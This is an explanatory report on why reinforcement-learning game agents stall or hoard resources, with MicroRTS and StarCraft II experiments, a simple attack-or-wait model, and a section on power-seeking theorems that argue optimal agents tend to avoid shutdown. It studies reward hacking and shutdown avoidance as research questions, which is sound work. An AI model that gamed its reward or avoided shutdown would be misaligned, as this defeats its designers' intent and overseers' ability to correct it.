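# Stalling and resource hoarding by reinforcement learning agents that face weak opponents

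## What stalling and hoarding are, and how game-playing agents are trained

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to make higher scores more likely. Researchers have used this method to build programs that play Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 at or above professional level. In competitive games, it sometimes also produces two unwanted behaviours, stalling and hoarding. Stalling means prolonging a game or running out its time limit instead of trying to win. Hoarding means gathering or keeping resources beyond what helps to win.

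Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, trained agents on MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game in which workers mine resources, buildings produce units and soldiers fight. The opponent chose moves at random, favoring attacks and harvesting. One typical agent raised workers, built barracks, produced soldiers and attacked enemy units, but still had not won by time step 6,000. Other agents with the same training focused mostly on harvesting and production. An agent that learned only from the final result of each game was about to win at step 440.

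### The vocabulary of training

The agent is the program that chooses the moves. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action in a given situation. For example, a MicroRTS policy might give a worker next to a resource a 90% chance of harvesting it and a 10% chance of walking on.

A reward is the number that the agent receives after a step, such as +1 for a harvested resource. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, and the agent is trained to maximize the average return. Most methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Huang and Ontañón used γ = 0.99. At that rate, a 10-point win counts for about 3.7 points if it is 100 steps away, and for less than a tenth of a point if it is 500 steps away. Discounting therefore favours early wins over late ones, but it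 can also make a distant win count for less than a modest reward that is available soon.

An episode is one game from start to finish. Most experiments also set a time limit, the step at which an unfinished game stops. *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) ended its training games after 2,000 ticks of the game clock. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) declared a tie after 30 minutes. If an unfinished game counts as a draw, a player who cannot win can also avoid losing by holding out until the limit.

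Game-playing agents can be trained with outcome reward, which comes only at the end of a game, or with shaped reward, which also comes during play. Vinyals and colleagues used an outcome reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and called this the reward they really cared about. Huang and colleagues gave their MicroRTS agents shaped reward: +10 for winning and −10 for losing, but also +1 for each harvested resource, each worker and each valid attack, +4 for each combat unit and +0.2 for each building. Ignoring discounting, ten harvested resources give as much reward as a win, and three combat units give more. Huang and colleagues noted that agents could collect more shaped reward through other good behaviour than by winning outright, but they kept the reward for winning modest because anecdotal evidence suggested that very large rewards make learning worse.

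Researchers accept this risk because agents rewarded only for the outcome often learn nothing. In another of Huang and Ontañón's tasks, the agent had to produce combat units. Ten training runs that rewarded only finished units averaged 0.00 units per game, while runs that also rewarded harvesting and building averaged 9.57. The dungeon game NetHack is a more extreme case. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way* that complete victory there is so rare that rewarding it alone gives no usable signal, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's running score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points.

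StarCraft II also has a running score, which adds up a player's current resources, completed research, and surviving units and buildings. Mining raises the score, losing units lowers it, and spending resources on an army doesn't change it. An agent that learns from changes in this score gains nothing directly by attacking, and risks losing units. Shaping of this sort can change which policy is best, unless it takes a restricted form called potential-based shaping. Mixed rewards are still in use. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) combines the result of a MicroRTS game with rewards for collecting resources, building, attacking and producing soldiers.

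### Where the opponents come from

Some opponents are scripted programs, which follow rules a person wrote. Huang and colleagues trained agents against CoacAI, the winner of the 2020 MicroRTS competition. StarCraft II comes with a scripted opponent that has ten difficulty levels. At the top three, it cheats by taking extra resources or seeing more of the map. Scripts run fast and behave consistently, but their strategies are narrow and, Vinyals and colleagues warn, easy to exploit.

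A frozen agent is a trained policy that has stopped learning. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones*, a 2026 study of drones that hunt another drone, describes the usual routine, in which one side is frozen while the other adapts to it, and then they swap. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the broader term "self-play" for training against copies or past versions of the learner. The simplest kind always uses the latest copy. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) also describes a kind that draws older versions at random so that the learner keeps its ability to beat them. Large projects often combine these sources in a league, a pool of past and specialised agents used as training opponents.

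Whatever the source, training pushes the policy towards a best response, the game theory term for the strategy that earns the most reward against a given set of opponents. Zhang and colleagues define it relative to those opponents, so a best response may do badly against others. For example, an agent that trains only against players who never attack gains nothing by learning to defend.

### Telling patience from stalling

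Much good play looks like stalling or hoarding. To win at StarCraft II, a player must accumulate resources, put up production buildings and raise an army before destroying the enemy's buildings. Huang and colleagues' best MicroRTS agent usually beat CoacAI by harvesting efficiently with two workers while other workers rushed the enemy base, and by producing soldiers later.

Caution can be just as sound when the contest is already decided. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained drones mainly on rewards for passing gates and completing laps ahead of a rival. Against a competitive rival, their drone averaged 5.9 metres per second and crossed the final gate at 8.3. Once the rival had crashed, the average fell to 5.3 and the speed at the final gate to 5.4. The drone still flew the course, but slower flight was the better choice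 because, with the rival out of the race, it could lose its rewards only by crashing.

A workable test is to keep the trained agent fixed, change the opponent or the time limit, and check whether the behaviour still helps it win. An agent that builds an economy in order to attack will attack whether the time limit is thirty minutes or sixty, while an agent that is only running down the clock will keep doing so under the longer limit. Huang and Ontañón's task of producing combat units shows how changing the opponent would work. Agents trained with shaped reward harvested every resource on the map before making soldiers, and had three soldiers at step 1,410. An agent trained with Huang and Ontañón's own method harvested and produced soldiers at the same time, and had three by step 890. The slower order carried no penalty in this task, but Huang and Ontañón point out that it would have against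 an enemy that attacked early, because only the second agent would have had soldiers ready to defend.

A tennis agent described in *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (Mohan, 2025) is a harder case. It trained in a simulated match where each shot wins the point, loses it or continues the rally with set probabilities. The agent won 98% to 100% of its matches, but it played defensively and drew out the rallies, which Mohan treats as a defect of the reward. The agent did receive 0.05 for every continued rally, against about 1 for a point won. But Mohan's own table suggests that defensive play also won more points in this simulator. Before adjustments for fatigue and other factors, an aggressive groundstroke wins the point 16% of the time and loses it 15%, while a neutral one wins 9% and loses 7%. A player who repeats one of these shots until the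 point ends wins about 52% of points with the aggressive shot and 56% with the neutral one. The defensive style also persisted against a somewhat stronger opponent. The simulated opponent was a set of probabilities and never adapted, so it remains unknown how the style would fare against one that learned to punish soft shots.

The test can also mislead. Leenders and colleagues trained an ordinary agent for comparison with their own system, and it won only 1% of its games against one strong opponent that it had not met in training. Such a low win rate may come from unfamiliarity with the opponent, without any stalling. Researchers therefore need to examine what the agent does during the game as well as its win rates against new opponents.

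A degenerate strategy is a behaviour that earns high reward in training without the play that the designer wanted, and that usually fails once the opponent changes. The broader term is specification gaming, or reward hacking, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They add that admirable and undesirable surprises lie on a spectrum, and that they have no objective way to tell them apart. In a competitive game the designer's intention is at least easy to state, so a test based on winning can help to distinguish them.

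### Weak and overpowered opponents

In this report, a weak opponent is one that seldom punishes delay or passivity, whether because it is passive, random, scripted or unskilled. An overpowered opponent is one that the learner, at its present skill, almost never beats. Both terms are relative to the learner, so the same program can be overpowered in the first week of training and weak in the third. According to the drone study, some past versions used in self-play are too weak, and others too strong, to give the learner a useful signal. Mohan addressed this by raising the opponent's skill in stages, after training against an opponent of fixed skill had failed.

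The easiest built-in StarCraft II player was too strong for DeepMind's first baseline agents to beat, but too weak to defeat the best of them within 30 minutes. Against an opponent like this, a draw is the best result the agent has learned to get.

### Three possible causes

One possible cause of hoarding is a reward for the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with three states: an ordinary state with no reward, a means where the agent loses one point per step, and an end that gives a large reward M. After reaching the end, the agent returns to the ordinary state and spends a long time there. The best policy passes through the means to the end as often as it can. But if the designer adds a reward of M/20 to the means, the agent can earn M/20 at every step by staying there, or M once per cycle by going on to the end.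 Staying earns more if a cycle takes more than about twenty steps, and an agent that stays does as badly as possible under the original reward. If the means is mining and the end is victory, this behavior is hoarding, though the comparison is loose because a strategy game ends and the paper's agent runs forever.

Another possible cause is an opponent that does not punish the behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues treat the training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward. Dharna and colleagues also distinguish flawed rewards from environments that constrain the agent too little. An opponent that never attacks an undefended mine is an example of the latter problem. If this is the main fault, training against a stronger or more aggressive opponent should remove the behaviour without any change to the reward.

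The remaining possible cause is that the agent has not yet learned to win. Training makes actions more likely when they lead to better returns than expected. An agent that has never won has only draws and losses to compare, so if a draw scores 0 and a loss scores −1, training reinforces whatever led to the draws. Huang and Ontañón suspected a related problem, that long runs of games with zero reward made a policy settle too early on a few actions. Skipping the updates from such games helped in some of their tests and hurt in others, so their suspicion remains unconfirmed.

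"Specification gaming" is an awkward name for this last case. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) requires that an action be both unintended and high-scoring. An agent that draws every game because it cannot win scores 0 when a win would score 1. Its reward may be sound, and it might only need more practice or an easier opponent.

These causes can also act together. In the MicroRTS games against the random player, Huang and Ontañón scored a loss as −1 and a win as +1. Agents trained on results alone averaged slightly below zero, and those trained on shaped reward averaged slightly above it. The best average, 0.52, came from a main agent that learned from results alone but at first played moves chosen by a helper trained on shaped reward. All the agents faced the same opponent, so its weakness alone cannot explain the games that dragged on. The shaped reward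 seems to explain part of the problem, and the difficulty of finding a first win without it explains another part.

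## What theory predicts: when waiting earns more than winning

A game with only two moves can show how the reward, the opponent and the agent's skill trade off. At each step the agent either attacks or waits. An attack ends the game immediately, and the agent gains W with probability p and otherwise loses L. If the agent waits, it immediately receives c, the designer's reward for harvesting, building or merely surviving. With probability h, the opponent then ends the game on the next step and the agent loses L. Otherwise the agent faces the same choice again.

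Each possible cause of stalling and hoarding has its own symbol. If the reward is for the wrong thing, c is positive. If the opponent is weak, h is close to zero. If the learner cannot yet win, perhaps because its opponent is overpowered, p is small. Both h and p can be small at once, since an opponent may defend almost perfectly but never attack.

### Attack now or wait for ever

The value of attacking is the average result of an attack:

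A = pW − (1 − p)L

Call the value of waiting for ever V. The agent gets c now. One step later, when the discount factor γ applies, it has either lost L or returned to the same position, which is still worth V:

V = c + γ[−hL + (1 − h)V]

Solving for V gives:

V = (c − γhL) / (1 − γ(1 − h))

The agent could also wait for a while and then attack. If it waits k times first, its value is:

V + [γ(1 − h)]ᵏ × (A − V)

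As long as γ(1 − h) is below 1, this value moves steadily from A towards V as k grows, so the agent should attack at once if A is larger and never attack if V is larger. No intermediate delay does better, and neither does attacking at random moments, which only averages these values.

Waiting is better when V exceeds A, which rearranges to:

c > (1 − γ)A + γh(A + L)

The left side is the reward for waiting one step. On the right, (1 − γ)A is the value the agent gives up by delaying its attack by one step, and γh(A + L) is the expected loss from the risk that the opponent strikes first.

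### Hoarding when waiting pays

Suppose that an agent receives 10 for a win, −10 for a loss and 0.2 for each step of waiting, and that γ is 0.99. These figures are close to the MicroRTS rewards of Huang and colleagues, where one harvest every five steps gives an average of 0.2 per step. If the agent is certain to win when it attacks (p = 1) and the opponent is completely passive (h = 0), attacking is worth 10 and waiting forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20. The agent therefore earns twice as much by never attacking, even though it could win on its next move.

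A small amount of danger reverses this. If the opponent has a 2% chance of ending the game on each step, waiting is worth only about 0.07, because the expected losses almost exactly cancel the income. The agent should hoard only when h is below about 0.005, or one attack every 200 steps on average, and should attack otherwise. Hoarding is therefore profitable in this example only against a very passive opponent.

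In most games the income also runs out. If the map holds enough resources for 100 steps of harvesting, the best policy against a passive opponent is to collect all of them and then win, which is worth about 16.3. For the first 100 steps, an agent following this policy looks the same as one that will never attack. Huang and Ontañón's agents similarly harvested every resource on the map before making soldiers.

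The designer can remove the hoarding in this example by cutting c below 0.1 per step. Potential-based shaping is a more systematic way to stop rewarding delay. Huang and colleagues picked their reward weights by hand with very little tuning, but they recorded wins and losses separately and used that record to choose the best of four training runs for each version of their agent. Selecting runs this way would tend to discard any that had settled into hoarding, but it wouldn't prevent the hoarding.

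### Stalling when outmatched

Now suppose waiting earns no reward (c = 0), W and L are both 1, and the agent wins only one attack in ten. Attacking is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.80. If the opponent has a 1% chance of winning on each step and γ = 0.99, waiting is worth about −0.50, so the agent should stall even though it will eventually lose.

Discounting causes this. At γ = 0.99, a penalty shrinks by 1% for each step that the agent postpones it. One can also read the discount factor as a 1% chance per step that the game ends with no further reward or penalty. The opponent also has about a 1% chance of winning on each step, so the agent loses before the game ends this way about half the time.

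If γ is 1 and there is no time limit, waiting is worth −1, because the opponent is certain to strike eventually and a late loss counts as much as an early one. The agent should then attack, which gives it a one in ten chance of winning. With a 100-step limit that counts as a draw, waiting is worth about −0.63 even at γ = 1, because the agent has a 37% chance of surviving all 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and otherwise loses. The agent is more likely to draw by holding out than to win by attacking, and stalling is again the better choice.

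Discounting thus has opposite effects on a player who expects to win and one who expects to lose. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.97 stops the hoarding in the example, because the value of waiting against the passive opponent falls from 20 to 6.7 while an immediate win is still worth 10. But the same change makes stalling more attractive to the outmatched agent, because it raises the value of waiting from −0.50 to −0.24. No single discount factor fixes both problems, since stopping the hoarding requires one below 0.98 and getting the outmatched agent to attack requires one above about 0.9975.

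The outmatched agent should also keep stalling against a much more dangerous opponent than the hoarder should. At γ = 0.99, it should stall until the opponent's chance of ending the game reaches about 4% per step, eight times the rate that stops the hoarding. The threshold is higher because the outmatched agent's attack will probably fail, so attacking becomes the better choice only when waiting is much riskier.

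### Dawdling when ahead

An agent can also delay a win that it could take immediately. If the discount factor γ is 1, waiting earns no reward and the opponent is harmless, then every policy that is certain to win is worth exactly W, whether it wins now, in 10 steps or in 1,000 steps. If γ is 0.999 instead, delaying the win by 100 steps reduces its value by about 9.5%.

At each step, waiting once more and then winning is worth as much as winning now, so an agent that breaks this tie by waiting never makes a move that looks worse than the alternative. But if it waits at every step, it never wins and receives 0 instead of W.

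*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Its standard reward depends only on the result, so the program has no explicit reason to win quickly. Once victory seems assured, it often makes moves that humans see as clearly inferior, and occasionally these moves lose the advantage and change the result.

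Schmidt and colleagues trained agents on a small game in which two chess kings face each other on a board 3 squares wide and 9 long. A player wins by reaching the far row or capturing the other king, and the game is a draw if neither has won after 180 moves, counting both players' moves. In one position, one move leads to a win in 11 moves and another to a win in 15. Agents trained only on the result took time to unlearn moves that led to timeouts against a perfect opponent. During one plateau in training, an agent kept making moves that preserved a theoretical win but delayed it until the game timed out.

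This is close to the tie in the model, but not identical. A timeout scored halfway between a win and a loss, so a perfect learner would have avoided it. The agents mistakenly treated each winning position as good enough without making progress. Even at the end of training, the agents trained only on results did not resist as long as they could in lost positions. The model accounts for that too, because delay gains nothing if a loss carries the same penalty whenever it comes and the opponent is sure to win before the limit.

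### What a time limit changes

Whether a limit encourages waiting depends partly on how the learning algorithm handles the final step. Many algorithms bootstrap, meaning they use their own estimate of the next position's value in place of rewards not yet seen. After an ordinary step with reward r, the algorithm moves its estimate for the current position towards r + γv, where v is its estimate for the next position. After a step that truly ends the game, there is no next position, so the algorithm moves its estimate towards r alone.

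Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the purpose of a time limit should determine how the algorithm handles it. If the limit is part of the task, as in a game that the rules declare drawn after 30 minutes, the algorithm should treat it as a true ending and the agent should be able to see how much time remains. If experimenters impose the limit only to restart training more often, the algorithm should treat it as an interruption and keep adding γv at the cut-off.

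Treating the time limit as an interruption gives waiting the same value as in a game with no limit. The table compares that value with the value under a 100-step limit that ends the game at 0. In the hoarding rows, the agent keeps whatever it has collected by step 100.

| Case | Attack at once | Wait, limit as interruption | Wait, limit as true ending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hoarding, h = 0, γ = 0.99 | 10 | 20 | 12.7 |
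| Hoarding, h = 0.02, γ = 0.99 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Outmatched, γ = 0.99 | −0.80 | −0.50 | −0.43 |
| Outmatched, γ = 1 | −0.80 | −1.00 | −0.63 |

Treating the time limit as a true ending makes hoarding less valuable, because the income stops there. With a limit below 69 steps, waiting for the whole game would be worth less than winning at once. For the outmatched agent, a true ending makes stalling more valuable, because the game ends before the agent loses. At γ = 1, treating the limit as an interruption instead is enough to switch this agent's best policy from stalling to attacking.

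The outmatched agent's best choice also depends on the length of the limit. At γ = 1, it should hold out only if no more than 160 steps remain. With more time left, its chance of surviving to the draw is so small that attacking at once is better. Retraining with a much longer limit should therefore remove this kind of stalling at γ = 1, but it would not at γ = 0.99, where discounting alone makes waiting worthwhile.

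If the agent can see the clock, its best policy may change during the game. Against the passive opponent, it should hoard for 99 steps and attack on the hundredth, which earns 16.3. Pardo and colleagues give a similar example, the Last Moment problem. An agent starts in a safe place and can jump once for a reward of 1, but after the jump it loses 1 on every remaining step. The best policy is to stay put until the last step and then jump. An agent cannot learn this policy if it cannot see the time.

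A hidden clock also distorts the learner's estimates. Suppose the hoarding agent waits through every 100-step game and its algorithm treats the limit as a true ending. To the agent, the game appears to end at random on one step in 100. Its estimate for waiting then settles where v = 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.99 × v, which gives 10.05, although waiting out the full game is really worth 12.7 from the start. Because the estimate is barely above the 10 points for winning, a small error could lead the agent to choose either one.

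Pardo and colleagues found effects of this kind in experiments. One used a small grid with rewards of 50 and 20 points in opposite corners, where each move lost the agent 1 point, staying put lost it nothing and a game lasted three steps. An agent that saw the remaining time went to the nearest reward if it could get there in time, and otherwise stayed put. An agent that couldn't see the time headed for the nearest reward even when it was too far away to reach. When the algorithm treated the time limit as an interruption, the agent learned to head for the 50-point corner from everywhere in the grid.

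Their experiments with the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, come closer to hoarding. The robot earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. In some runs at γ = 1, an agent that could not see the clock learned to stay in place and collect the bonus, which Pardo and colleagues attribute to unstable training caused by the hidden limit. An agent that saw the clock hopped forward and threw itself ahead just before time ran out. With γ = 0.99 and the limit treated as an interruption, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. None of these tests included an opponent, so they support the account of time limits but cannot show how an opponent would change the result.

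A deadline can also make an agent take more risks. In another task from the same work, a car is stuck in a queue and earns 1 only if it reaches an exit. Staying in the queue is safe but slow, and overtaking is faster but risks a crash. Running out of time and crashing both earn 0, so the agent has no reason to avoid overtaking once the queue is too slow to get it to the exit in time. In a competitive game that scores a timeout above a loss, the weaker player does have a reason to play safe.

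Some game experiments use different time limits for training and testing. Huang and colleagues capped training games at 2,000 ticks and test games at 4,000, so an agent that had learned only to survive until the limit would have had to survive twice as long in testing.

### Gathering as a means to win

So far the agent has collected resources only because it is rewarded for doing so, but resources also help it win. To separate the two motives, we set c back to 0 and let gathering improve the attack. Suppose the agent starts with a 50% chance of winning, each step of gathering removes a tenth of its remaining chance of losing, and W and L are both 1.

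At γ = 0.99 against a passive opponent, the agent should gather for 23 steps and then attack with a 96% chance of winning. If the opponent ends the game on 2% of steps, the agent should gather for 9 steps and attack with an 81% chance. Unlike the hoarder in the earlier example, this agent stops gathering when it gains less from better chances than it loses by waiting.

There is no stopping point if γ is 1 and the opponent is passive. Each further step of gathering slightly raises the chance of winning, and the delay doesn't reduce the reward. An agent that keeps gathering for this reason never attacks, even though the reward is sound. A weak opponent can therefore cause endless gathering even without any reward for resources, provided that nothing else penalizes delay.

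Removing the reward for resources would stop an agent that gathers them for that reward, but not one that gathers them in order to win. Stopping the second agent would take a more dangerous opponent or some penalty for delay.

### The power-seeking theorem

Resources are useful for many goals besides winning a game. Some researchers have argued that capable agents will therefore tend to acquire them whatever their final goal is, a claim known as instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a formal version of part of this claim.

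The theory assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent sees the full state and follows the best possible policy. Each state has a reward, which the agent collects on every step it spends there. A state's power is, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many different reward functions. The definition leaves out the reward of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence, and rescales the total so that it stays finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

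For example, an agent at a fork in the road can go left to one place where it can stay forever, or right to a choice of two such places. If the reward of each place is a random number between 0 and 1, the place on the left offers 1/2 on average, and the better of the two on the right offers 2/3. Because there are more places on the right, the best of the three is there two times out of three, so an agent that cares only about its long-run reward will usually go right.

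The theorem replaces random rewards with rearrangements, which are the different ways of assigning a reward function's values to states. It applies when the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, meaning that swapping pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. The agent must also be unable to reach the states behind each action except by taking that action now. Under these conditions, for any reward function and every discount factor, at least as many rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other.

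Such exact symmetry is rare. Another result requires only that the agent's possible long-run outcomes match, but it applies to agents that maximize average reward per step (γ = 1). It implies that these agents tend not to end up in any one given state where they could remain forever if other such states are available. These states include ones the agent can never leave, such as the end of a game or being switched off. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, a player about to meet a ghost could reach thousands of other long-run outcomes by staying alive. For most ways of assigning rewards to the states, the best policy avoids dying immediately, even though most of those rewards look nothing like the game's real score.

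This is relevant to stalling because winning also ends the game. Suppose an agent can rest indefinitely in any of 99 positions or win and end in one final position. If 100 different rewards are assigned to these positions at random, the won position has the highest reward in only one case in 100. But an outcome reward puts all the reward on the final result, so it is one of the rare cases in which ending the game is best. When an agent is known to have an outcome reward, the attack-or-wait model is a better guide than this count.

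The theorem also does not show that agents gather resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, for γ close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Seeking power, as they define it, is not always optimal. In one environment they construct, a move that leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. They add that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can observe only part of the state.

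The main criticism of this count, made by Thorstad (2026) in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is that an agent pursues its own values, not rearrangements of them. We can therefore infer little about a given agent from the fact that most rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown, unless the agent could easily have acquired those other values. Thorstad compares this with a person who chooses to help an old woman across the street instead of robbing her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make the person likely to have wanted to harm her.

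Thorstad also describes a variation that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. One could accept this, and then offering agents a Dreamland would be an easy way to make them harmless. Or one could reply that a sensible agent would value all these similar states alike, but then counting states no longer supports the conclusion about shutdown either.

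The same problem arises in strategy games. Recording a stockpile to the last unit creates many more states than recording it in hundreds, although the extra detail may not affect play. I think this is a serious objection to predicting a particular agent's behaviour from the number of states alone.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. They note that some rearrangements are more likely in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that a reward that does not favour harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

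Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result from optimal policies to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that training gives an agent some goal consistent with the rewards it received. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. This partly answers Thorstad because it considers only goals that training allows, but the conclusion still depends on which of those goals the agent acquires.

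Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without information about what the agent wants. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Tarsney also faults the earlier theorems for assuming that agents maximize a discounted sum of rewards. This criticism matters little for game-playing agents, which are usually trained to do exactly that. The ranking problem still applies to them, because without knowing the reward, one cannot say whether ten more workers or five more soldiers give an agent more power.

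### What the model leaves out

The attack-or-wait model assumes that the agent knows p and h, but a real learner has to discover them by playing. If an attack succeeds one time in ten, about one learner in eight will lose its first 20 attacks and may conclude that attacking never works. Once it stops attacking, it collects no evidence to correct the mistake.

Also, p isn't fixed, because it improves with practice. In the outmatched example at γ = 0.99, attacking becomes better than waiting once the agent wins about 25% of its attacks. An agent that starts at 10% might reach 25% if it kept attacking, but its best policy at 10% is to wait, so it doesn't get the practice it needs to improve.

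Errors in learning matter most when the options are close in value. At h = 0.005, hoarding is worth 10.07 and winning is worth 10, and about 61% of 100-step games pass without an attack by the opponent, so a learner could easily settle on either policy. Turner and colleagues make the related point that the value of keeping options open depends on which options the agent knows how to use. On one side of their example environment, two actions among an astronomically large number lead to two valuable outcomes. An optimal agent has more power on that side, but a learner that will never find those actions can do more on the other side.

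Finally, the model assumes that the opponent never adapts. A learning opponent could notice that the agent waits and attack more often, which would raise h. In the hoarding example, raising h from 0 to 0.02 would cut the value of waiting from 20 to almost nothing. The opponent could also strengthen its defences while the agent waits, which would lower p and make waiting more attractive. When both players learn, neither p nor h stays constant, and the problem is to find an equilibrium between two policies instead of a best response to one. Scripted and frozen opponents fit the model better because their rules do not change while the agent waits.

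## Experiments with fixed weak opponents

In the attack-or-wait model, an agent may delay because of its reward, its opponent or its own low chance of winning. Experiments can begin to separate these causes by varying one while holding another fixed. In MicroRTS, Huang and Ontañón compared several rewards, using the same random player as the opponent. In Pommerman, a game in which players try to blow each other up, another team used a single outcome reward and recorded how the agent's behaviour changed as it trained against careless opponents.

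### Different rewards, one random player

Huang and Ontañón trained agents to defeat the random player on a 10-by-10 map. It was five times as likely to attack, harvest or deliver a resource as to take any other action, but it had no plan. Both sides could give an order to only one unit at a time. The outcome reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The shaped reward had eight parts:

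| Event | Shaped reward |
|---|---:|
| Producing a combat unit | +7 |
| Winning the game | +5 |
| Harvesting a resource | +1 |
| Delivering a resource to the base | +1 |
| Producing a worker | +1 |
| Ordering a valid attack | +1 |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 |
| Moving the nearest unit one square closer to the enemy base | +0.2 |

An agent earns more for producing a single combat unit than for winning, and losing carries no penalty. Only the reward for approaching the enemy is hard to exploit, because a unit that backs away loses what it gained by advancing. In the attack-or-wait model, with γ = 0.99 and a harmless opponent, waiting is worth more than an immediate 5-point win when other activities earn more than 0.05 per step. An agent exceeds that rate if it delivers a resource more than once every 40 steps or produces a combat unit more than once every 140 steps.

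Huang and Ontañón trained ten agents with each method, each from a different random seed. Against a player with no plan, agents trained on outcome reward alone averaged −0.07 per game, and those trained on shaped reward barely outperformed the opponent, averaging 0.08. These averages equal the share of games won minus the share lost, so 0.08 could mean 8% wins and 92% draws, or 54% wins and 46% losses.

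### How action guidance works

Huang and Ontañón wanted the agent to find its first wins with the help of shaped reward but to learn only from the outcome. Their method, action guidance, works as follows:

1. The training program creates two policies. A helper learns from shaped reward, and the main agent learns from outcome reward.
2. At each step of a game, a random draw decides which policy chooses the move. At first the helper chooses 95% of the moves.
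3. The program scores every game twice, once with each reward.
4. Both policies learn from all the moves, including those that the other one chose.
5. After a set number of training steps, the helper's share of the moves starts to fall at a constant rate. It ends at zero or at one half, depending on the version.

Step 4 needs a correction, because the main agent is learning from moves it might not have made. For each move, the algorithm calculates the ratio

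ρ = (probability the main agent gives the move) / (probability given by the policy that chose it)

Suppose the helper had a 50% chance of harvesting and the main agent would have had a 10% chance. Then ρ is 0.2, and the move counts for a fifth as much in the main agent's update. The algorithm also estimates the move's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the usual move in that position. It then adjusts the main agent's probabilities to increase the smaller of these two quantities:

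ρ × advantage

clip(ρ, 0.9, 1.1) × advantage

Here "clip" means to raise ratios below 0.9 to 0.9 and lower ratios above 1.1 to 1.1. This stops one batch of games from changing the policy too much. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the moves in a game, but that product varies so much that learning becomes unreliable.

The method came in three versions. In the slow handover, the helper kept its 95% share for 2 million steps and lost it over the next 7 million. In the fast handover, these periods were 800,000 and 1 million steps. In the shared version, the helper's share fell to 50% over 2 million steps and stayed there. Huang and Ontañón ran each version with and without the rule that skips updates from batches with no reward.

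| Training method | Average result | Spread across ten runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outcome reward | −0.07 | ±0.03 |
| Outcome reward, skipping empty batches | −0.05 | ±0.03 |
| Shaped reward | 0.08 | ±0.17 |
| Slow handover | 0.11 | ±0.35 |
| Slow handover, skipping empty batches | 0.52 | ±0.35 |
| Shared control | 0.40 | ±0.37 |
| Shared control, skipping empty batches | 0.30 | ±0.42 |
| Fast handover | −0.06 | ±0.04 |
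| Fast handover, skipping empty batches | −0.05 | ±0.03 |

The best version averaged 0.52, but the runs differed widely. If the spreads are standard deviations, its lead over shaped reward is about 3.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck even though it was the best of six guided versions. The fast handovers did no better than outcome reward alone, and the slow handover without skipping did about as well as shaped reward. So replacing shaped reward with outcome reward was not enough to produce wins. The main agent also needed enough guidance and, in the slow handover, the skipping rule.

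### What the MicroRTS agents did

The agents' behaviour gives clearer evidence about the reward than their average results do. Huang and Ontañón found that agents from the best guided version almost always learned to rush the enemy with workers. This is an efficient way to beat a random player, and it explains the game that was nearly over at time 440. Some agents trained on shaped reward also learned the rush, while others concentrated on harvesting and producing units. Huang and Ontañón think these very different styles earned similar amounts of shaped reward, so training did little to favour the one that won quickly.

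Discounting gave the outcome-trained agents a strong incentive to win quickly. The training software skipped nine ticks of the game clock between decisions, so time 440 corresponds to about 44 decisions and time 6,000 to about 600. At γ = 0.99, a win after 44 decisions keeps about 64% of its value, while a win after 600 keeps about 0.2%. An agent trained on shaped reward faces the same discount, but it can collect other rewards before it wins.

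This does not fully explain why the shaped agent was still playing at time 6,000. The map holds a limited supply of resources, and the model predicts that an agent will finish the game once its other sources of reward run out. The agent may have kept finding smaller rewards, such as those for attacks, or it may never have learned how to finish. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

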